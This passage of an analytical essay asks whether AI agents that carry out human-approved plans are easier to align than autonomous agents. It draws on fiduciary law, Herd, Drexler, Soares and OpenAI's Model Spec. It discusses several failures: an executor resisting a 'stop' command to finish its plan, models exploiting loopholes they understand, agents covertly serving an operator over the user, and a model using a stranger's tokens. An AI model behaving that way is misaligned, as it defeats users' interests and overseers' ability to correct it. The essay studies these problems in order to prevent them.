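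Software can enforce many rules of this kind. For example, the developer's tool could refuse to delete anything until a test had restored the backup. The legal duty transfers least well to cases that no specific rule covers. A court applies the duty of loyalty to a human agent's conduct afterwards, with plenty of time and after hearing both sides. An AI executor has to apply it alone, in the middle of a run, so the approver still depends on its judgement. Kolt remarks that translating the duty of loyalty for AI agents is, on some level, the alignment problem.

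### Do language models understand the duty?

In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) argues that legal standards are a good way to tell an AI system what we want. In his hypothetical example, a client asks an AI adviser to maximise her wealth at retirement, and it takes enormous risks. Its designers then tell it to maximise the chance of a comfortable minimum, and it makes her rich on paper with assets she can't sell. Each new wording leaves another gap, whereas a short reference to fiduciary duty draws on a long record of decisions about what acting for someone else requires.

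More specific rules don't always remove the need for judgement either. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce simple speed limits. Given the same driving data, their programs differed significantly in the number and type of traffic tickets they issued.

Nay tested whether models understood the standard by using US court opinions to create thousands of labelled questions about fiduciary obligations. OpenAI's latest model at the time answered 78% correctly, its previous release 73%, and a model from the company's 2020 GPT-3 paper 27%, which was worse than guessing. Nay concluded that models were beginning to understand the duty and would keep improving.

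These results are old, and current models would very probably score higher. But a high score wouldn't show that a model acts loyally. A court opinion presents the relevant facts as a legal dispute, whereas an executor has to notice the conflict during routine work. Models can also identify what someone wants and still do something else, as Choi and colleagues' loophole experiment showed. A better test would give an executor the hidden instruction about storage and record whether it obeys, tells the developer or asks her.

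### What could replace a court's questions?

Several things that help to keep human agents loyal are missing when the agent is software, but most have a partial substitute:

| What helps with human agents | What an AI executor lacks | Possible substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of penalties | A stake in money or freedom | Training; the operator's liability | Training may not cover the case |
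| Assets to surrender | Property | The operator's assets | The operator may be small or hard to identify |
| Reputation | Concern about its own name | The operator's reputation | Users may never learn what happened |
| Questioning in court | A reliable account of its motives | Logs and experiments | The operator often controls access |

Just telling the executor about a penalty is a poor substitute, since Okamoto and colleagues found that this can encourage models to break a rule.

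Evidence is the most promising item. Kolt notes that AI agents can record their activities automatically and in detail, though the reasoning they write down may not reflect how they reached a decision. An operator's hidden instructions are also written down, so a court that obtained them could read "prefer our storage" instead of inferring a secret arrangement from someone's behaviour.

Investigators can also run experiments that would be impossible with a person. They could give the executor the same backup task 50 times with the hidden instruction and 50 times without it. If it chose the operator's storage in 40 runs with the instruction and 3 without, the instruction would almost certainly be the cause. A preference that came from training would be harder to isolate, because there may be no version of the model without it. Investigators would also need the version that did the original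 work.

Outsiders often lack the access they need to check whether an AI agent has been loyal. Kolt describes proposals for real-time monitoring, activity logs, labels that identify AI agents, and wider access to models for outside auditors. Without such measures, users could seldom enforce a right to loyalty.

### Whose agent is it?

A duty of loyalty only works if the executor knows whom to be loyal to, and the model's maker, the operator and the user may each give it instructions. Riedl and Desai examine the February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company's models should behave. It ranks the platform's instructions first, then those of developers who build products on the model, then the user's. In one of its examples, a shop's assistant declines to sell a competitor's product and offers to describe the shop's own.

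Ranking the operator's instructions above the user's is fine for a shop's AI assistant, since customers know that it works for the shop. The same behaviour would be disloyal in an agent offered as the user's personal shopper. But giving the user the final word wouldn't work either, because operators could then no longer block defamatory requests and other harmful uses. Desai and Riedl conclude that the ranking may have to vary with the situation. A reasonable starting point would be to let operators openly restrict what the executor does for the user, but not secretly direct it against her.

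The maker can cause a conflict without any commercial motive. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, an agent asked to buy a record player chooses the more expensive of two identical ones because its seller is committed to ending animal cruelty, a value the model acquired in training. They consider this disloyal too, since the user pays for a preference she may not share. The agent could avoid the problem by showing her both offers and explaining the difference.

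Sometimes one system serves people with opposing interests, as when a company's agents negotiate for both the buyer and the seller of the same product. A human agent can ask all the principals to consent, but Kolt points out that this is impractical for a system with millions of them. Trust law has a duty of impartiality for trustees with several beneficiaries. As Benthall and Shekman explain, the trustee must keep self-interest and favouritism out of how they balance the beneficiaries' interests, but doesn't have to treat them equally. An auditor could at least check for favouritism, for example by testing whether sellers who pay the company more get better results.

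An executor may also delegate part of its work to other agents. A human agent may normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency. Kolt asks whether an AI subagent should report only to the agent that created it or also to the person they both act for. If it reports only to that agent, the developer may not learn about an obstacle the subagent disclosed.

People outside the relationship need protection too. A human agent who hides that he is buying for someone else can become personally liable for the price, which encourages him to disclose whom he represents. Software can't be liable, so this incentive disappears unless the law makes someone else liable. Riedl and Desai give the example of programs that reserve restaurant tables and resell the bookings. If nobody turns up, the restaurant may be unable to find anyone to charge. They recommend training AI agents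 to disclose whom they represent.

Even an agent that fulfils its duty of loyalty can harm outsiders. Riedl and Desai argue that an AI agent should be loyal to its principal except where that would break the law. Kolt thinks this kind of single-minded loyalty is too narrow, because an agent running a shop could treat customers unfairly or buy goods that do great environmental damage. He wants agents to promote a wider range of interests, but leaves open whose interests and how to weigh them.

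Riedl and Desai's rule is easier for an executor to apply, but it leaves strangers protected only by the law. It would have required the OpenAI research model that used a stranger's cryptocurrency tokens to stop only if using them was illegal.

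## Is a plan-following executor easier to align than an autonomous agent?

People who separate planning from acting still have to trust the executor, but they may be trusting it with less. An autonomous agent gets a broad aim, such as "keep our databases in good order", and decides for itself what to work on, how to do it and when to stop. The developer's executor gets five approved steps. Both could run on the same model, so the claim that an executor is easier to align is mostly about the job it is given. The same faults should do less damage when a model carries out approved plans than when it picks its own aims.

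### What makes the executor's job easier

Drexler gives much of the argument that a plan-following executor is easier to align in *Role Architectures*, written when GPT-4 was new and people could easily get public chatbots to misbehave. He blames this on companies offering one system for every purpose and letting a whole population probe it. Making a system behave well in every possible situation seems hard, but it should be much easier to make one useful and harmless in a single role with known inputs and a known set of actions. The executor of the database plan has to handle accounts, backups and logins sensibly, but it doesn't need good views on medicine or politics.

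The job can also have a shorter horizon. Drexler recommends *episodic* tasks, which each start from the same fixed model with no memory of earlier tasks. A system without that memory has little opportunity to pursue a scheme across many runs, and someone who has watched it do 100 clear-outs has some evidence of how it will do the next one. Persistent memory weakens both advantages. Drexler accepts it for focused work, such as adding designs to an engineering library, but wants the stored information to be readable so that people can audit where it came from and how systems use it. He admits that this may reduce capability somewhat.

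He adds that proposing a long-term plan can be a short task. That helps with the planner but not the executor, since carrying out a one-year plan takes a year. People could divide the year among many short-lived executors, but each would need notes from the one before, and whatever writes those notes determines much of what the next executor does.

An executor doesn't have to choose a goal either. Drexler argues that language models needn't have goals of their own, because learning to predict text doesn't give a model preferences about the state of the world. But they can play any character in their training data, including deceptive and power-seeking ones, and he notes that further training on human feedback could create strong preferences. This caveat matters more now that developers train agents to keep working when something blocks them. An executor trained this way may have acquired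 the goal of finishing the job, which nobody wrote into the plan.

### Herd's argument for following instructions

People can also correct an executor by giving it new instructions. Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, bases an alignment proposal on this. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that can learn and reason about any topic, and Herd has in mind one that also has goals and can act alone. He compares two goals developers could try to give it, following its principals' instructions and promoting human values. An approved plan is in effect a long instruction, so most of his argument applies to an executor, though he doesn't specifically discuss approved plans.

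Herd wants a system that will "do what I mean and check", and compares it to a perfect employee. When the employee's boss first asks for some reports, she repeats back which ones she will prepare, where she will get the information and when she will finish. If he tells her to increase sales of one product, she doesn't do it by taking customers away from another product. Even if she is certain that he deeply wants a holiday, she won't arrange one without asking.

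According to Herd, such a system learns what people tend to mean by what they say, which is different from what they want. Developers therefore wouldn't have to work out what a good long-term future looks like before launching the system.

People would correct the system largely by talking to it. They can ask how it would interpret a command before they give it, tell it to check before doing anything consequential, and rebuild it if they don't like the answers. Herd thinks they could turn a rough initial alignment into a better one this way. The system would have to make some attempt to follow instructions from the start and take months or years to go from nearly human to superhuman ability, so that people had time to question and rebuild it.

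The developer can use the same method on a small scale. Before approving the plan, she can ask what the executor will do if the database blocks a deletion, then write the answer she wants into the plan.

A good answer doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though. The models in Choi and colleagues' experiments could identify what the user meant and used the loophole anyway. One commenter on Herd's post doubted that telling a system to be truthful would help with questions whose answers nobody can easily check, such as whether an alignment method will keep working on much more capable systems. The commenter argued that people would tend to reward pleasant answers during training and might later buy the system that gave them. The answers to the developer's questions are mostly easier to check, because she can block a deletion on a copy of the database and see what happens.

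Herd claims that building such an AGI is a better idea than trying to build one with human values, and that developers will probably try it. He doesn't claim that it is a good idea, and thinks pausing development would probably be wiser.

### Herd's second thoughts

A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd (2025) was less confident that the approach would be easy, though he still thought it was probably easier than full value alignment. He was more confident that developers would try it, partly because it lets the people who build an AGI keep control of it.

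One problem he describes also applies to plans. Current training rewards a model for fulfilling its last instruction. A capable system that cared about this above all else would have a reason to resist any change to its instructions, because with a new goal it would never complete the old one. Suppose an executor cares most about completing the approved plan, and the developer notices that it is deleting the wrong accounts and types "stop". The executor would treat her message as an obstacle to the plan. Training a model to value plan completion too highly could therefore make it hard to correct, even though executors were supposed to be safer because they are easy to correct.

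Herd's proposed fix is to rank some standing instructions, with shutting down on command first, staying open to new instructions second and the current task third. If following the *next* instruction came first, the system would have no reason to resist a change of task, but it would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't follow any instructions afterwards. He finds this ranking uncomfortably close to a "clumsy hack", but notes that current models can already prioritise several goals quite well.

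His other problems are less specific to plans. The system has to recognise its principals, and people can trick current language models into obeying almost anyone. Even a faithful system will carry out foolish or malicious instructions, which becomes more dangerous as more people control powerful systems. Developers also train models to do several things at once, such as following instructions, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. A system with a memory could reason about how these aims fit together, keep its conclusions and so change its own alignment. For example, an executor might decide once that "clear out" permits deleting orders, save that interpretation in a note, and apply it in every later run.

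A commenter objected that Herd had ignored the main difficulty, which is getting a capable system to adopt the intended goal. Herd replied that he had left this out on purpose to focus on what could go wrong even if training basically worked. The omission limits what his comparison can show, because developers who can't reliably give a system any particular goal can't reliably give it the goal of following plans either.

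In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares grants that deference to human operators is plausibly a lot easier to achieve than a complete and correct set of values, since it is a simpler idea. But he thinks its simplicity doesn't solve the problem of how to direct a system towards deference, or how to keep it directed there once its abilities suddenly start to extend to many new areas. If he is right, aligning an executor may be easier than aligning an autonomous agent but still too hard.

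### Does value learning come back through the gaps?

Another commenter on Herd's 2025 post challenged his distinction between what people mean and what they want. The commenter argued that everyone wants a system to do what they mean rather than literally what they say, and that what they mean depends on what they value. A system that followed instructions perfectly would therefore have to understand its principal's values perfectly and be motivated to act on them, which the commenter considered functionally the same as having those values. The commenter added that such a system would stop when asked, because every instruction would carry an unspoken wish that it stop when asked.

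Someone else agreed that value learning had re-entered the problem, but denied that a person's values determine what the system should do. For example, a man who keeps trying and failing to quit smoking may not really want to smoke, so that each cigarette is a mistake, or he may want to smoke, so that trying to quit is the mistake. If he tells an executor to repeat last month's shopping order, which included cigarettes, the first interpretation implies leaving them out and the second implies buying them.

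The interpretations can also differ in how much initiative they call for. In another example from the exchange, a system told to fetch coffee changes the person's life so that he sleeps better and no longer wants any. Because the interpretations conflict, developers have some freedom to choose how a system resolves the conflict. A system that stays close to the words and leaves the initiative to the person will look much more like an instruction-follower than one that acts on its own idea of what is good for him.

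Herd accepted that naive obedience and complete alignment with the principal's values lie on a continuum. He argued that instruction-following tolerates much more error, because the principal can specify as much as she likes, the system can ask her questions, and she can tell it to always check before doing anything she might hate.

The database plan supports Herd here, because an executor can often fill a gap acceptably without knowing exactly what the developer wants. Suppose 43 accounts have a status field that reads "closed", 40 have a closing date, and 35 have both. The executor doesn't know which definition she had in mind. It can delete the 35 accounts that are closed in both senses and list the other 13 in its report. Let A₁ be the set of actions she would accept if she meant the status field, and A₂ the set she would accept if she meant the closing date. The executor only needs an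 action that belongs to both sets:

a ∈ A₁ ∩ A₂

This requires knowing much less about her values than choosing the single best action would. It works here because leaving 13 accounts for later does her very little harm.

The commenter's objection is stronger when no action belongs to both sets. If someone must sign a lease today or lose the building, waiting means losing it, so the executor has to guess what its principal would prefer unless it can reach her in time. The method also depends on considering the right interpretations. One of the 35 accounts may belong to a colleague who still needs it, and an executor that considers only status fields and closing dates will delete it.

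### Does one part end up doing all the thinking?

Soares had another objection to dividing the work, aimed at an earlier version of Drexler's idea in which separate AI "services" each handle part of a large problem. He wrote it as a dialogue with an imaginary Drexler and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one. In his view, either the separate systems lack what is essential to intelligence and don't matter, or one of them has enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. A system that carries out a plan to develop a new drug, for example, must be able to do much of what a research team does, even if we call it an executor.

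When this reply came up in a discussion of Dalrymple's open agency architecture, he accepted that one part would need something like general intelligence. He placed that part in the planning stage, where formal specifications and checks against them would direct it at the intended objective. He also did not object to the charge that he was bypassing the central problem, if that problem was to build a system to which humanity would happily defer forever. He thought something closer to value learning would be necessary in the long run, and offered his architecture as a compromise for a world with little time and not enough theory.

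Another participant thought this made the central problem harder than necessary. It would be enough to build a system that gains whatever new understanding an impressive real-world task requires, without killing anyone. The participant suspected that Dalrymple's scheme, like many others, kept moving the dangerous part to where it was harder to see. Dalrymple answered that the scientific part of his scheme would mostly consolidate what people already know. He said that engineering is the part that needs ingenuity far faster than a human's, and that the formal model is meant to help people confirm that the engineering does what they wanted.

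Another reply in the discussion was that Soares had misunderstood Drexler, whose argument about preventing collusion among AI systems doesn't assume that any of them has limited intelligence. This fits Drexler's position that arbitrarily capable models could fill any of the roles. Drexler can then accept that one part is as intelligent as Soares fears and still deny that it raises the whole alignment problem, because the harm it can do also depends on its task, its tools and how much time it has.

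However, Dalrymple's answer doesn't apply to the plans people approve today. He can put the intelligence in the planning stage because that stage produces a complete policy, which software can check before anything happens. A plan in ordinary English specifies far less, so some of the intelligence has to be in the executor. Drexler's answer applies to the extent that the role limits what the executor can do. A login with restricted permissions can limit an executor that is clearing out a database. For drug development, an executor with access narrow enough to be safe might be unable to do the work.

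### A business trip and a European division

Much of this dispute depends on how much of the difficulty of alignment comes from choosing goals and how much from filling gaps in the plan. Approving a plan lets people choose the goals. Two tasks from the sources show how different the gaps left to the executor can be.

Booking a business trip is an easy case. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user asks an assistant to plan and book four days in London with meetings near Canary Wharf. The assistant restates the job before it starts. It will book round-trip flights from San Francisco, three hotel nights and local transport, spend at most $4,000, finish within 24 hours, and assume that the user prefers non-stop flights. The aim is uncontroversial. The open choices, such as which hotel to book, are few and familiar, and the user can fix most bad choices for a limited sum.

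Herd's example of a hard task is creating a European division of a company. He says a good employee wouldn't make elaborate commitments on her own, because each possible plan opens some opportunities and closes others, and her boss will want to be consulted. Even after the boss approves a plan, the executor has to decide which managers to hire and what to promise suppliers. The plan might not specify whether the division should expand quickly or make a profit first, which is a choice of ends. As a task gets longer, more of the gaps in its plan involve choices like this, so people who thought they had kept the choice of ends have delegated some of it.

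A simple calculation shows how ends and gaps interact. Suppose a task has n open choices that matter, and the system settles each one unacceptably with probability e, independently of the others. An autonomous agent also has a probability g of choosing an unacceptable aim. The risks are then

executor: 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

autonomous agent: 1 − (1 − g)(1 − e)ⁿ

The difference between them, g(1 − e)ⁿ, is what people gain by choosing the aim themselves, if they choose it well. Here are some invented values:

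| Task | n | e | g | Executor | Autonomous agent | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business trip | 5 | 1% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 0.1 |
| European division | 200 | 1% | 10% | 86.6% | 87.9% | 1.3 |
| European division, better gap-filling | 200 | 0.1% | 10% | 18.1% | 26.3% | 8.2 |

Choosing the aim helps little with the trip, because the agent was very unlikely to get it wrong. It also helps little with the European division in the second row, because the executor will almost certainly spoil the work some other way. It helps most when the task is hard and the executor already fills gaps well. To keep the risk of at least one bad choice below 5% over 200 choices, e, the chance that any one choice is bad, would have to be below about 0.026%. Frequent correction can help a great deal. If people notice and reverse nine in ten bad choices, the effect is the same as reducing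 e from 1% to 0.1%, but the choices must be reversible and people need enough time to review them.

The calculation treats every failure as equally bad, which in one respect favours the critic. An agent that adopts a dangerous aim and pursues it skilfully could do far more harm than an executor that picks the wrong supplier. Anyone who thinks most of the danger comes from such agents should value the separation highly, even if it hardly changes the rate of failure. Soares would presumably reply that a system capable of creating the division could adopt a dangerous aim in either job.

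Ji and colleagues found that agents act much less safely when a request is vague about its target, and Oota and colleagues found that agents rarely keep to long plans. But neither experiment compared an executor with an agent that chose its own aims, so the results don't show how much separating execution from the choice of aims improves safety.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI doesn't expect instructions to be complete. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* says a model doing agentic work should "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". The detailed rules date from September 2025, when the company added principles for agents that act in the world, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). It compared the agent to a consultant working under an agreed scope. OpenAI listed no changes to these rules in its August 2026 update, though that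 update also included small edits it didn't describe.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec requires the model and the user to share a clear *scope of autonomy*, which covers the sub-goals the model may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable (including the time, money and access it may use), and when it must pause. Every scope needs a time limit, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. Any subagents must stay within the same scope. The model may not hack, deceive, acquire resources or create subagents unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorises it.

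The model must stay within the scope even when leaving it seems to be in the user's interest. If it can't finish the task inside the scope, or could do much better with a wider one, it must tell the user and ask. A model that follows this rule behaves much like Herd's employee, who doesn't arrange the holiday. OpenAI also forbids the model to adopt goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown or collecting credentials. The ban even covers OpenAI's own aim of benefiting humanity. The model may consider that aim when it interprets the rules, but may not act on it directly unless someone instructs it to.

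So OpenAI tries to keep the distinction that the commenter on Herd's post challenged. The model should use what it knows of people's unstated wishes to interpret an instruction, but shouldn't pursue those wishes independently. If a user describes a conflict with a colleague, for instance, the model may suggest how to approach him but must not message him itself. The distinction is less clear when the instruction is to "sort out the schedule with the team", since sending messages might be part of the job.

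The rules would settle several of the open choices in the database plan, or at least narrow them:

- **The administrator's password.** OpenAI counts expanding permissions as a side effect, and the scope has to cover the access a task needs. The executor should use its own login or ask.
- **A blocked deletion.** The model should prefer actions that are easy to reverse, which favours skipping the account and reporting it over deleting the orders.
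- **The meaning of "closed".** If doubt remains, the model should make a reasonable assumption and choose something acceptable in every plausible scenario. Deleting only the 35 accounts that are closed in both senses would satisfy this.

The model still has to judge what is reasonable, which scenarios are plausible and when a question is worth asking. OpenAI wants it to avoid trivial questions, partly because users who get too many may start confirming everything automatically. OpenAI also recommends recording each scope in a format that software can check, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest finishing time and the maximum cost. The program around the model could enforce those fields. But the format also has a free-text field for additional details, and OpenAI still depends on how the model interprets that text.

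These rules set out how models should behave, but they don't show how reliably models follow them. OpenAI has published tests of how well its models comply with the *Model Spec*, but the tests cover only text conversations, so people outside the company can't use the published scores to judge how reliably a model stays within an agreed scope when it carries out a plan. When OpenAI released the tests, it was testing agentic behaviour internally and planned to extend the public collection later.
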